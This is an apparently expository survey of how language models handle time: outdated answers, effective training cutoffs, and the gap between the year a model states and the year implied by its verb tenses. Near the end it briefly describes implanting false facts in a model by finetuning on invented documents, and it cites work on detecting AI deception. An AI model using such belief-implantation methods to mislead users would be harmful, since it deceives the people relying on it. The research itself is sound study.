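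Real models learn from much richer text. If the pages included dates, a model could learn to expect Marsh after "In 2019" and Odell after "In 2021". But a user who asks "Who is the mayor?" gives no date.

The effect of deduplication on p depends on small details. If the eight old copies are identical and so are the two new ones, exact matching leaves one of each, and p falls to 0.5. If the old copies differ in their footnote numbers, exact matching keeps all eight but only one of the new ones, and p rises to 8/9. A fuzzy method that treated all ten as the same page and kept one at random would keep an old one eight times in ten, and in those cases the model would never see Odell's name. A developer could instead repeat the newer text, a technique also used in building the Pile. Counting each new page five times gives ten pages for Odell and eight for Marsh, and p falls to 0.44.

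The 0.8 in the original example is a good estimate of how often a page in this corpus names Marsh, but a poor estimate of the probability that she is mayor, because it counts copied pages as if they were independent reports. If only Marsh and Odell could be mayor, and a reporter who checks at the town hall gets the name right nine times in ten, then one report naming Marsh multiplies the odds in her favour by 9 (0.9 divided by 0.1). If a second reporter checks independently and also names Marsh, the odds are multiplied by 9 again, for a combined factor of 81. But a website that copies the first report will name Marsh whether that report was right or wrong, so the copy should not change the odds. Log loss still counts the copy as one more page to predict, just as it would an independent report.

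Even independent reports wouldn't be enough, because they come from different years. If eight independent reporters named Marsh as mayor in 2019 and two named Odell in 2021, the two later reports should easily outweigh the eight earlier ones on who was mayor in 2021. But a predictor that can't tell the dates apart will still favour Marsh by four to one.

### The method repeated on newer models

In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (August 2026), van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues applied the perplexity method to five newer models and read the estimates for eight older ones off Cheng and colleagues' graph. In all 13 models, the month of lowest perplexity was earlier than the end of the training data, by an average of 2.71 years.

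| Model | End of training data | Lowest perplexity | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five models trained on the Pile | September 2020 | March 2020 | 6 |
| OLMo 7B | February or March 2023 | February or March 2020 | 36 |
| Falcon-RW 7B | January or February 2023 | January 2020 | 36 or 37 |
| RedPajama 7B | June 2023 | June 2019 | 48 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | December 2023 | November 2020 | 37 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | December 2023 | May 2019 | 55 |
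| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | May 2019 | 55 |
| OLMo 2 1B | December 2023 | October 2018 | 62 |
| OLMo 2 7B | December 2023 | September 2018 | 63 |

The average combines two very different groups. The Pile models are off by six months, while the other eight are off by three to just over five years, with an average of about four.

Van Adrichem and colleagues treat these distances as errors because they want to estimate when a model's training data ends. The method is poor for that purpose, and their own estimate, which uses the verb tense a model expects after a given year, is off by only about ten months on average. But an effective cutoff should differ from the end of the data when a model matches an older version of a source. The Pile's data ends in September 2020 and its copy of Wikipedia dates from March, so what van Adrichem and colleagues count as a six-month error for these models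 is a correct answer to Cheng and colleagues' question.

The 2019 date for Llama 3.1 8B is harder to interpret. The document counts for RedPajama and the Pythia comparison suggest that such dates reflect old copies in the training data. The OLMo 2 models, which have the earliest dates in the table, also tend to give outdated answers when asked about the latest holder of an office or prize. But perplexity covers every token in a passage, and few of those tokens depend on facts that have changed. Thomas and colleagues trained separate small models on each year's web text and found that each model predicted text from neighbouring years best. The length, topics and grammar of web pages had also changed over those years. A model trained mostly on older pages might therefore predict an older Wikipedia page better because of how it is written, even if the model has learned the newer facts. Li and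 colleagues base one of their Wikipedia tests on proper nouns alone, and suggest that this may separate lasting facts from changes in formatting.

Some months' text may also be harder for any model to predict. Both Li and colleagues and Thomas and colleagues correct for this by subtracting a reference model's score on the same text. Cheng and colleagues only rescale each model's curve, which doesn't change the month of its lowest point. Uneven difficulty alone can't explain why the RedPajama and Pile models, tested on the same pages, have different low points, but it could shift all the dates somewhat. The test pages also stop at April 2023. If van Adrichem and colleagues used the same months, their method would have dated a model with data up to December 2023 at least eight months before its cutoff.

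The version of a page that a model matches best is not necessarily the latest one it learned from. In the ten-copies example, the predictor favours the old page but still gives Odell a probability of 0.2, which it could only have learned from the newer pages. The May 2019 date is fairly good evidence that old versions of popular Wikipedia pages strongly influence Llama 3.1 8B, but weak evidence that the model learned nothing about 2022. We can also infer little from it about Eastmere, since the test used heavily edited pages, and a page about a small town may have few copies of any date.

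*ViAdminShift* (2026) cites effective cutoffs that lag behind the stated ones as a possible reason that models still default to Vietnam's old administrative map after the 2025 reform, but it does not measure the models' training data.

### The last months before a cutoff

A model may also know little about the months just before its cutoff because people had not yet written much about them. When a mayor takes office, the local paper may report it that week, but directories, encyclopedia pages and passing mentions in other stories appear over the following years. A developer who stops collecting text a month after the mayor takes office misses most of this writing.

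Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025) examined this pattern in *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, using a database of about 100 million statements from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The database's makers had asked the model for facts about one subject, then about every new person, place or thing named in the answers, and so on. About 2.7 million of the statements contain a date. The number of these statements per year peaks at 2020 and falls steeply around the model's reported cutoff of June 2024. The database lists 232 deaths in 2024, which decline over the year to fewer than 20 in each month from June onwards. Deaths don't become rarer as a cutoff approaches, so the decline up to June probably reflects how little the model had learned about recent deaths. The sample is small, and only about 75% of the database's statements were accurate, so the figure for any single month is uncertain.

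When tested with questions, all the models in *Time Awareness in Large Language Models* (2024) did worse on recent events than on older ones, with a clear drop toward the cutoff. The suggested explanation is that older facts are more widely available, more settled and repeated more often in training text. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found two separate drops for many models. Claude Sonnet 4, which has a reported cutoff of January 2025, had one at February 2023 and another at December 2024.

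Li and colleagues observed the delay directly by training models on one monthly dump after another and testing each on Wikipedia's text from every month. The models often predicted a month's proper nouns best only after training on dumps from years later, even when the researchers mixed in no older data. One explanation they offer is that Common Crawl is slow to pick up changes to Wikipedia.

The delay makes the problem of old copies worse. Suppose the web gains one page a month naming the current mayor of Eastmere, and Odell replaces Marsh after she has served four years. If the developer stops collecting pages three months later, the corpus has 48 pages for Marsh and 3 for Odell, and the predictor from the earlier example would give Marsh a probability of 0.94. Odell would need four years in office to match her page count. A new president would overtake a predecessor much sooner, because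 a national election produces many pages within days. Moving the cutoff a year later would help with Odell, but anyone who became mayor near the end of that year would be as poorly covered as he was.

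## Which year's facts a model answers with

In the example of the ten copies, the model's most probable answer is "Marsh", even though it has also learned Odell's name. A model whose corpus had no page about Odell would give the same wrong answer, but would need new text to get it right. The model that has learned about Odell may only need a different question or a little further training.

### Text written after training ended

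Early studies mostly measured the effect of leaving newer text out of training. In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) trained a language model on documents from before October 2017 and tested it on documents from 2018 and 2019. They compared it with a second model of the same design, trained on the same amount of text but including other documents from the two test years. On their largest news collection, the first model's perplexity was 16% higher than the second's, and the difference was larger for later articles. The first model's performance worsened fastest on proper nouns and numbers, and it did badly on the names of politicians who had changed office. Making the model larger did not stop the decline.

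Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, studied practical tasks instead. They finetuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, by training it further on a smaller set of examples. For each of eight tasks, they kept the test fixed and varied the years the examples came from. When the examples and the test were five years apart, scores out of 100 fell by as much as 40 points for identifying a US politician's party from a tweet, but by only about 1 point for guessing the rating in a Yelp review. Models finetuned on newer examples also did worse on older text.

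Some of this decline is unrelated to outdated facts. Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015, and the reverse was true by 2020, so a model could make errors just by predicting each party at its old rate. Neither study tests whether a model trained on both an old fact and its replacement will answer with the replacement.

### One question with many years of answers

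Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024), in *Set the Clock*, tested this with questions whose answers change often enough that an answer shows which year it comes from. They had GPT-4 write questions about Wikipedia tables with a date column, and kept the 20,148 that had at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023. The questions don't mention a date. The researchers checked 200 by hand and found that 92.5% were sound.

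Researchers compared each of a model's answers with the correct answer for every year. They scored each comparison with F1, which measures the overlap between the words of two answers on a scale from 0 to 100. If Marsh was mayor of Eastmere in 2019 but not in 2021, the answer "Marsh" would score 100 for 2019 and 0 for 2021. The year with the highest average score over thousands of questions is the one whose facts the model's answers fit best.

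Meta's Llama 2 tended to answer with facts from 2019, although its training data runs to September 2022. The largest version, with 70 billion weights, scored 17.2 against the answers for 2022. When Zhao and colleagues scored each answer against whichever year it fitted best, the average rose to 55.9. Some of the difference is luck, because the test questions had about 17 different answers on average, which gave a wrong guess many chances to match one. Still, the difference suggests that many of the model's mistakes were facts that had once been true. Ordinary post-training didn't help. Tülu 2, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions, scored 16.2 for 2022.

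Zhao and colleagues then tried three ways of moving the answers toward 2022:

- **Prompting.** They added the words "as of year 2022, the answer is" to each question and put five example questions with 2022 answers in front of it. The score for 2022 rose from 17.2 to 27.4.
- **Finetuning to one year.** They trained the model on 5,000 questions with 2022 answers, without mentioning a date. They chose questions for which the model had already come closest to the right answer in ten attempts, so the training would mostly reinforce answers it could already give. The score rose to 27.9, an improvement of 62%.
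- **Adaptive finetuning.** For each training question, they worked back from 2022 to the latest year whose answer the model could produce. They then trained it to state that year before answering. It scored 25.7 for 2022, but its answers were the most likely to be right for some year.

Memorising the 5,000 training answers probably doesn't explain the finetuned model's improvement, because the test questions came from different Wikipedia pages and the gain was no larger on those that resembled the training questions. Learning the format of the test doesn't explain it either, since finetuning on answers from randomly chosen years did not make the model more current. Finetuning on Natural Questions, an older question set, shifted the model's answers toward those that were correct in 2017. Developers who reuse old question sets in post-training may therefore be making their models' answers more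 outdated.

The method can also align a model to an earlier year. Finetuning on answers for 2010 raised the score for that year to 2.8 times its original value. Llama 2 did best when aligned to 2019, out of the six target years tested.

A few thousand examples about other subjects can't teach a model who held a particular office in 2022. When the finetuned model gave a correct name that it hadn't given before finetuning, it had probably learned that name in pretraining but had repeated older testimony by default. This can't account for every outdated answer, though. The best score for 2022 was only 27.9, and the experiment can't show how many of the remaining answers Llama 2 had never learned.

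### Attaching a date to each training text

A developer could also deal with conflicting reports during training. Dhingra, Cole and colleagues pointed out in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2022) that training usually ignores when a text was written. A model may read that LeBron James plays for the Cavaliers and that he plays for the Lakers, with nothing to show that the two claims date from different times. They call the result averaging, where the model spreads its probability over several answers and has little confidence in any of them.

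Ordinary training of this kind estimates P(y | x), the probability of a missing name y given the surrounding text x. Dhingra and colleagues started each text with a phrase such as "year: 2018", so that the model estimated P(y | x, t) instead, where t is the year of the text.

The ten Eastmere pages show why this should help. Without dates, the lowest average log loss a predictor can reach on them is about 0.50. If the eight old pages begin with "year: 2019" and the two new ones with "year: 2021", a predictor can reach zero loss by giving Marsh a probability of 1 after the first phrase and Odell a probability of 1 after the second. The same solution would work with eighty old pages, because each name follows a different phrase. But no page begins with "year: 2026", so the training text does not determine what the predictor should answer for that year.

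To test the idea, Dhingra and colleagues built TempLAMA, a set of 50,310 fill-in-the-blank statements, each with a year, from facts in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. For example, "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for" should be completed with Real Madrid in 2012 and Juventus in 2019. They trained versions of Google's T5 model on news from 2010 to 2018. On facts from those years, the version trained with dates scored 29.6 and the version trained without them scored 28.1.

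That is a small gain, but the undated model's mistakes fit the explanation. It named Janet Yellen as chair of the Federal Reserve in 2019, when Jerome Powell had already replaced her, and Theresa May as British prime minister in 2011, when David Cameron held the office. So averaging often favours whichever name was most prominent over the whole period, which isn't always the older one, and it causes the most errors on facts that hold for only a few years.

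Only about 4% of the sentences in the news articles mentioned a year between 2010 and 2018, so the added phrase gave an approximate date to the other 96%. The date is approximate because an article from 2018 may be about something that happened in 2012. Neither the dated model nor the undated one could give an answer that had changed after 2018. The dated model scored higher on statements about 2019 and 2020 (22.2 against 19.8) because it was better at carrying forward the facts that had stayed the same.

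### Adding newer text later

Developers can also update a finished model by continuing its pretraining on newer text. This takes less compute than starting again, but the new text can overwrite what the model learned from the old. When Dhingra and colleagues added articles from 2019, the undated model improved on that year and got worse on 2010 to 2018. The dated model lost very little on the earlier years if new articles made up at most 60% of the mixture. With equal parts old and new text, 10,000 further training steps gave results as good as 300,000 steps of retraining.

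Continued pretraining without dates has had mixed results. Lazaridou and colleagues updated their model a little after each new document. Its perplexity on words that had recently become common fell from 110 to 66, but its overall perplexity hardly changed. Luu and colleagues found that GPT-2, finetuned on politicians' tweets from 2015, scored 48.4 on tweets from 2020. Pretraining it further on 2020 tweets before finetuning on the 2015 tweets raised the score only to 50.8, while finetuning on labelled tweets from 2020 raised it to 78.0.

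### Outdated answers from newer models

Models newer than Llama 2 also give outdated answers. *When Facts Change* (Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models, including Llama 4 and GPT-5-mini, on facts from the announcements of two cloud computing services and from World Health Organization reports on disease outbreaks. The correct answer was the latest one published before the model's reported cutoff. On open-ended questions, the models were right 12% to 51% of the time and gave an outdated answer 23% to 54% of the time.

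Accuracy rose to between 53% and 76% when the same questions were multiple-choice. Models often gave an outdated answer to the open question and then picked the current one from the list. Nakshatri and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the newer facts but failed to recall them. This is plausible, but the list shows the model the right answer and allows lucky guesses. The models also may not have been trained on some of the latest announcements.

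Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, set a stricter test for whether a model holds the newer fact. They collected 8,746 changes of officeholder, including heads of government, chief executives and sports coaches. For each change, they compared the probabilities a model gave the old and new names when the question had no date and when it included a date from the new holder's term. They counted a conflict only if the old name was the more probable of the two without the date, the new name was the more probable with it, and the new name's probability with the date was reasonably high.

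In four open models that had not been through post-training, conflicts made up 4.1% to 10.3% of the changes for which the model could produce the newer name. The rate was highest for heads of state, at up to 23.5%. Across all the changes, each model favoured the old name 53% or 54% of the time, which is close to chance. In Llama 3.1 8B, only about one in eight of the cases where it favoured the old name met the test for a conflict, so the models may not have learned the newer name well for many of these offices. The models were small, with at most 8 billion weights, and many of the offices were obscure. Zhao and colleagues found that finetuning helped most on popular subjects and in the largest Llama 2, so hidden newer facts may be more common for such subjects and in larger models.

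Starting the question with a year, as in "In 2022:", produced the newer name in 61% to 81% of the conflicts. Hossain and colleagues had selected these cases for responding to a date, so the high rate partly reflects that selection. It is more informative to compare prompts on the same cases, where an instruction to answer with the most up-to-date fact worked only 15% to 42% of the time. Nakshatri and colleagues similarly found that giving the current date generally didn't help. This may be because a year within the training period matches text the model has read, while today's date or the word "current" may not. However, Hossain and colleagues had to know when the office changed hands to choose the right year, and an ordinary user usually doesn't know that.

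Stating a date in the question doesn't guarantee the right answer either. *EvolveBench* (Zhu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on facts at particular times. The best, GPT-4o, was right 72% of the time when the question named a single day and 76% when it gave the whole period. Models did much better on heads of state than on companies or athletes. Zhu and colleagues also placed a passage about a former officeholder before a question about the present one, as a search using an outdated index might. This lowered accuracy by an average of 18% across five models, so retrieving outdated text can cause errors that a model would otherwise have avoided.

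A model can also give the right current fact with the wrong date. *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering* (2025) describes a model that was asked whether Cheoyongmu, a Korean court dance, is on UNESCO's heritage list. It correctly answered yes, but gave the date as December 2011 instead of November 2009. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned when the fact became true.

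An outdated medical answer could lead to outdated treatment. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) tested models on 721 questions based on changing clinical guidelines and found that giving them search tools only partly solved the problem. Programmers sometimes need the older fact. *LibEvoBench* tests whether models can write code for a particular version of a software library. Many projects still depend on old versions, so a model aligned to the latest year would give their developers wrong answers.

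### Whether the lag has shrunk

These newer studies don't report which year a model's answers fit best, so they can't show whether Llama 2's lag of about three years has shrunk in later models. A rougher comparison is possible using results from Nakshatri and colleagues, who tested GPT-4.1-mini and its successor GPT-5-mini on changed and unchanged facts from the same sources. Both models have a listed cutoff of May 2024. The table gives the percentage of open questions each model answered correctly.

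| Source of the facts | GPT-4.1-mini, changed | GPT-4.1-mini, unchanged | GPT-5-mini, changed | GPT-5-mini, unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon cloud services | 22.9 | 41.7 | 29.6 | 55.4 |
| Microsoft cloud services | 26.8 | 38.4 | 29.5 | 49.8 |
| Disease outbreaks | 39.1 | 68.1 | 50.6 | 71.4 |

GPT-5-mini, the newer model, did better on changed facts from every source. For the two cloud services, it improved more on unchanged facts, so the gap between them and changed facts grew from 19 to 26 points for Amazon and from 12 to 20 for Microsoft. For disease outbreaks, the gap shrank from 29 points to 21. GPT-5-mini seems to have more knowledge overall, but it isn't consistently better at answering with the newer of two facts. Each figure comes from a single run, and developers have since released stronger models.

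*ViAdminShift*, from November 2026, could make such comparisons clearer. It stores the answers from before and after Vietnam's administrative reform and includes places that the reform left unchanged, so a tester can tell an outdated answer from a general lack of knowledge about Vietnam. But because it covers only one reform, it can't show how many years old an outdated answer is. Measuring that would take questions with many successive answers, like Zhao and colleagues', extended beyond 2023.

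## What year a model takes it to be

Llama 2's answers matched the facts of 2019 best, but this doesn't show that the model took the year to be 2019. Someone who returns from three years at sea may know today's date but only the old ministers' names. A model's weights contain no clock, so any year it takes to be the present must come from its training text or its input.

*AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes dispositionalism as the view that believing something means having a suitable set of dispositions across many actual and possible circumstances. A woman who believes that it is 2026 will write 2026 on a form, speak of 2025 in the past tense, and subtract her nephew's birth year from 2026 to work out his age. On this view, a model takes the year to be 2026 if its outputs fit that year across many such tasks. Some versions of the theory also require conscious experience, but researchers can test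 whether a model meets the conditions set by the others.

### The year in the verbs and the year in the answer

Van Adrichem and colleagues tested two of these dispositions. They call one the associative year. They gave a model the words "In 1960 there", "In 1961 there" and so on, and added up the probabilities of the past-tense continuations "was" and "were" and of the others, "is", "are" and "will". The associative year is the first year y for which

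P(was or were | "In y there") < P(is, are or will | "In y there")

The present and future tenses were grouped because "In 2025 there is" could continue with "an election scheduled". In every model, the five verbs accounted for over 90% of the probability on average.

The declarative year is the year a model states when asked what year it is. Van Adrichem and colleagues used ten prompts, such as "As of today, what is the year?", and averaged the answers. For base models, which have had pretraining but no post-training, they used unfinished sentences for the model to complete, such as "Today, the year is".

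In 13 base models, the associative year was on average 0.85 years from the end of the training data. It fell in the cutoff year for four models, one or two years earlier for eight, and a year later for one. Adding a month to the prompt reduced the average error slightly, to 0.75 years. More than half of the remaining error came from the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, which switched tense at January 2029.

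The switch also appeared with other openings, such as "In the magic show in 2020, there magically". It did not appear when the prompt named an event instead of a year. OLMo 2 models with data up to 2023 favored the past tense after "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there", though those games were in 2026. The tense seems to depend more on the number in the prompt than on knowledge of when things happen.

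The associative year is also a poor predictor of which facts a model will give. Van Adrichem and colleagues asked the same OLMo 2 models for the latest holder of 18 titles and offices, such as the most recent Olympic host. The base versions named the holder at their cutoff for 4% of prompts and an earlier holder for 81%. So a model can switch tense at 2023 and still name winners and ministers from earlier years.

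### Where the two years come from

The makers of OLMo 2 published its training data, so van Adrichem and colleagues could trace both years. The models are pretrained in two stages, first on a large web corpus and then on a smaller, more carefully chosen one. From the first stage to the second, the associative year moved from 2021 to 2023 in the 1-billion-weight model and from 2022 to 2024 in the larger one. It changed little during post-training.

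The researchers also counted how often each verb followed the exact phrase "In [year] there" in samples of the two corpora. Under the same definition, these counts gave an associative year of 2020 for the first stage and 2024 for the second, close to the network's.

The declarative year was unsettled throughout pretraining. At the end, the smaller model's ten answers averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years, and the model gave its chosen year a probability of only about 6%. After finetuning on example dialogues, the first step of post-training, all ten answers were 2023, the most common year in those dialogues, with an average probability of 60%.

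To find out whether the dialogues caused this, van Adrichem and colleagues retrained the smaller model on altered copies of them. In eight copies, they shifted every number from 1000 to 9999 by a fixed amount. The declarative year moved by the same amount in seven of them and was one year off in the eighth. A model trained on dialogues shifted 200 years later answered "2223". In another copy, they removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, and the model consistently answered 2021, though with a probability of only 19%. Learning to follow instructions apparently makes the answer consistent, while the years in the examples largely determine which year the model gives.

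A third source is the provider's system prompt. Testers of hosted models can easily mistake a date given there for the model's own answer. *Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) points out that some providers insert the current date without showing it to the user. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 could state the day's date when nothing in the visible prompt gave it.

### Looking for a shared mechanism

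If both years came from one stored date, the network might compute them in similar ways. Van Adrichem and colleagues looked for signs of this in the larger OLMo 2. For each token in a prompt, the network keeps a long list of numbers that it updates layer by layer. The researchers searched these lists for a single weighted sum that determines the tense. They ran the model on a prompt with one year, such as "In 1960, there", and replaced the value of that sum with its value from a prompt with another year, such as 2040. They then checked whether the model's preferred verb changed from "was" to "will".

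They found such a sum at the last token of the year, from layer 4 to layer 22. A randomly chosen sum gave the expected tense in only 14% of cases, those where the tense didn't need to change. The network seems to look up a tense for a year much as it looks up a fact about a person. In the early layers, the swap also worked with year-like numbers taken from arithmetic problems, so the sum there doesn't yet distinguish a date from any other four-digit number.

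Prompts that ask for the current year contain no year to swap, so the researchers switched off part of the network's computation at one token, over five layers at a time, and measured how much the preferred answer changed. Different tokens and layers mattered for "What is the current year?", "Date today:" and two similar prompts. The first token often mattered most, even when it had nothing to do with time. When they did the same with the tense prompts, the year and the last token mattered most.

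This is good evidence that the tense comes from a consistent lookup. It is weaker evidence that the two years have separate mechanisms, because a prompt without a year could not have shown an effect at the year. A more direct test is to change one of the years and check whether the other changes too.

### Moving one year without the other

Van Adrichem and colleagues tried three ways of changing the date in the smaller OLMo 2. The simplest was to state it in the system prompt. They finetuned the model on dialogues that all began with the system prompt "The current year is 2023", then replaced 2023 with each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250. The declarative year matched the prompt in 94.6% of cases, and the associative year in six cases (1.7%). The associative year stayed between 2019 and 2030 throughout, so it matched only when the prompt gave a year close to where it already was. In a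 version finetuned without a system prompt, the declarative year matched about half the time and the associative year 1.4% of the time.

If the Eastmere model behaved like this, a system prompt could make it state that the year is 2026, but it would still complete "In 2025 there" with "will be an election".

The other two methods, the finetuning on shifted years and weight editing, change the weights. Weight editing alters a small part of the network to change a particular association, such as the year that follows "The current year is". Van Adrichem and colleagues made separate edits for the stated year and for the tense. Each cell of the table lists the declarative year first, then the associative year.

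| Target year | Finetuning on shifted years | Edit aimed at the stated year | Edit aimed at the tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988 / 2020 | 1988 / 2023 | 2023 / 1988 |
| 2005 | 2005 / 2020 | 2005 / 2023 | 2023 / 1999 |
| 2008 | 2008 / 2020 | 2008 / 2022 | 2023 / 2005 |
| 2017 | 2017 / 2020 | 2017 / 2022 | 2022 / 2017 |
| 2029 | 2030 / 2029 | 2029 / 2022 | 2023 / 2029 |
| 2041 | 2041 / 2040 | 2041 / 2020 | 2023 / 2041 |
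| 2058 | 2058 / 2050 | 2058 / 2022 | 2023 / 2060 |
| 2223 | 2223 / 2022 | 2223 / 2020 | 2022 / 2223 |

Each edit changed its target year and left the other at about 2020 to 2023. Applying both edits to one model might change both years, but needing two edits would suggest that the model stores them separately.

Finetuning came closest to moving both the declarative and the associative year. With a target of 2041, the declarative year was exact and the associative year was one year short. But the associative year is only the point where the preferred tense first changes. When van Adrichem and colleagues scored the tenses for every year from 1900 to 2250, the models finetuned toward 2041 and 2058 did worse than a model that gives past and non-past verbs equal probability. Finetuning also never moved the associative year earlier than 2020, perhaps because the corpus contains a great deal of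 past-tense writing about 1990 or 2010 and very little of any kind about 2040.

The split is less clear in other models. Van Adrichem and colleagues repeated the system-prompt test on nine models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 families. Depending on the model, the declarative year matched 23% to 100% of target years, and the associative year matched 0.3% to 53.3%. The Qwen model with 27 billion weights scored highest on both. The one with 9 billion also stated every year correctly, but its associative year matched only 1.1% of the time. In two of the small models, the associative year matched more often than the declarative one. These figures count only exact matches, so an associative year that moved most of the way to its target counts the same as one that didn't move. The tense used by the small OLMo 2 clearly doesn't change when the date is stated, but "resists prompting"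 is too strong a description for the largest Qwen.

### What else a stated date changes

Developers put the date in a system prompt so that a model's answers will suit the present, and repeating the date is only a small part of that. *ViAdminShift* tested whether the date also affects which facts a model gives. It asked 12 recent models that know about Vietnam's 2025 reform which province an old ward (a local unit) belongs to. The first test switched off reasoning, the intermediate steps a model writes before answering. Even with the current date in the system prompt, ten of the 12 models named only the old province in 68% to 100% of their answers.

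Putting the date in the question usually worked better than putting it in the system prompt. For OpenAI's GPT-6, the rate of these outdated answers was 74 percentage points lower when the question began with "as of" and the month than when the system prompt gave today's date. With reasoning switched on, seven of the eight models tested this way gave no answers that named only the old province. The comparison used only 80 wards, with one run each, and the researchers designed it after seeing their first results.

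*ViAdminShift* suggests that a model may treat a date in the system prompt as the current date, but a date in the question as limiting the question to that time. If so, a model could recognize that it is 2026 and still describe an old address in the terms of the time it was written. Many of the paper's questions encourage this by naming a district that no longer exists. But some models also gave the old province when the question used only a ward's post-reform name, so the wording can't explain all the outdated answers.

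*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) describes prompts that instruct a model to answer as if its knowledge ended in an earlier year. Across three models, the prompts worked for about 82.5% of direct questions, such as who the US president was, but only 19.2% of questions about indirect effects. For example, a model given a 2018 cutoff should answer that the Tokyo Olympics will be held in 2020, because the pandemic that delayed them came after the cutoff. Two reasoning models had success rates between 48% and 72% on the indirect questions. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) reports that prompts based on recalling knowledge also helped, most of all on the indirect questions. Setting a knowledge cutoff is different from setting the present date, but in both cases it is much easier to change an answer that depends directly on the date than to change everything that follows from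 it.

A date can also change answers that shouldn't depend on it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave nine models questions unrelated to time and varied only the date in the system prompt, using the days of 2024. Between the best and worst dates, accuracy differed by up to 6 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and 14 on mathematics. No date was consistently better, and in the one model where they tested both, rewording the system prompt caused as much variation in accuracy as changing the date. A different answer after a change of date is therefore weak evidence that the model has used the date, unless the answer also changes in the right direction.

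### Two beliefs, one belief and a habit, or neither

On the dispositional view, the small OLMo 2 has no single belief about the date. With the right system prompt, it states that the year is 1950, but the verbs it predicts are those someone writing around 2020 would use. We can't simply pick one as its real view. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that models often contradict themselves, and that when a model only talks, it isn't obvious what evidence would show which assertion it really believes.

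Alternatively, the tense may be a grammatical habit rather than a belief. In January, people often write last year's date on a form, though they would give the right year if asked. The word counts support this reading, since they produce an associative year and nobody would say that a table of counts has a belief about the date. The failure with named events supports it too. The tense is also judged by a different standard from a belief. According to *Are language models rational?* (2024), beliefs differ from other representations in that they are correct only if they are true. But when a network learns from a 2019 article about plans for 2022, "will" is the right prediction, whatever the year is when someone uses the model. An associative year can therefore summarize the corpus accurately even when it is wrong about the present.

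Similar arguments count against treating the declarative year as a belief, since it follows the years in a few example dialogues or repeats the number in the system prompt. Learning something from patterns in text also doesn't stop it from being a belief. If it did, nearly all of a model's knowledge would be ruled out. The associative year alone is too narrow to be a belief, as the habit reading holds, but this doesn't show that the declarative year is one.

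Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Mind*, asked 12 models to rate how similar pairs of years are, a measure that uses neither verbs nor a direct question. They expected neighbouring years to seem least alike near a model's present, because people tend to notice finer differences close to their point of reference. Five models had a fairly clear low point in similarity, ranging from 2010 for Llama 3.1 70B to 2024 for GPT-4o. These dates are rough at best and don't settle what year a model takes it to be, because other properties of the numbers also affect the ratings and the researchers set the reference year to 2025 by hand for their main analysis.

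Evidence of how a model uses either year is missing. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) lists use as a criterion for belief, along with accuracy, coherence and uniformity. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) similarly treats the answer to one prompt as a measurement of a belief rather than the belief itself, and asks whether attributing the belief predicts what the model will do in new circumstances.

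The edited models would allow such a test. One of them has a declarative year of 2023 and an associative year of 2041. A researcher could ask it questions that depend on the present year but don't ask for the year or require a choice of verb tense, such as how old someone born in 1990 is, or whether a permit that runs until the end of 2030 still covers a stall at Eastmere market. If the model consistently answers 33 and yes, it is working from 2023, and its choice of tense is only a habit. If it consistently answers 51 and no, the associative year affects more than its choice of verbs. If the ages fit 2023 and the permits fit 2041, the model has no single present year. If neither year predicts its answers, then neither is a belief about the date.

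The researcher would need to repeat this with other target years and check that the ages change by the right amount, because of the noise that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found. It would also help to compare answers with and without reasoning. A model that first writes "the current year is 2023" can use that sentence in every later step, which might make its answers consistent even if its weights hold no single date. The test should also include larger models and other kinds of prompt. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried weight changes only on a model with 1 billion weights, tested no model with more than 27 billion, and used one family of tense prompts in the updating tests. They also measured the date mostly in whole years, which is little evidence of whether a model can keep track of a deadline next week.

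A further experiment could try to implant a date more thoroughly. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted false facts in Llama 3.3 70B. With a persuasive system prompt, the model used a false fact in related tasks but often abandoned it when challenged. Finetuning on 40,000 invented documents that took the fact for granted, mixed with ordinary web text, often implanted it more durably, except when it was plainly absurd. Van Adrichem and colleagues shifted the years only in dialogues, while the associative year comes from ordinary prose. Finetuning on news stories, minutes and letters that all assume the year is 2041 might therefore move both years together. The model's answers about ages and permits would then show whether it had acquired a date it could use.

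## Whether a model can tell where its knowledge ends

Even a model that takes the year to be 2026 can't work out how old its information is unless it also has a date for when that information ends. Asking the model for this date gives its self-reported cutoff, which may differ from the developer's reported cutoff. The measured knowledge boundary is the date after which the model's accuracy on a test of dated factual questions falls to about the level of guessing. The claim boundary is the date after which the model mostly stops claiming to know the answers.

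These dates can all differ. The Eastmere model has a reported cutoff of 2023, but it might give 2021 when a user asks for its cutoff. It might answer questions well about council votes held up to mid-2022, but claim to know the results of votes held as late as spring 2023.

A model has no direct access to any of these dates. People wrote its pretraining text before the model existed, so the text rarely describes it. Someone writing in 2022 couldn't have known that the developer would stop collecting text in 2023. The weights don't include a list of documents with their dates. A model could try to recall events month by month until it found no more, but it has no record to check its answers against.

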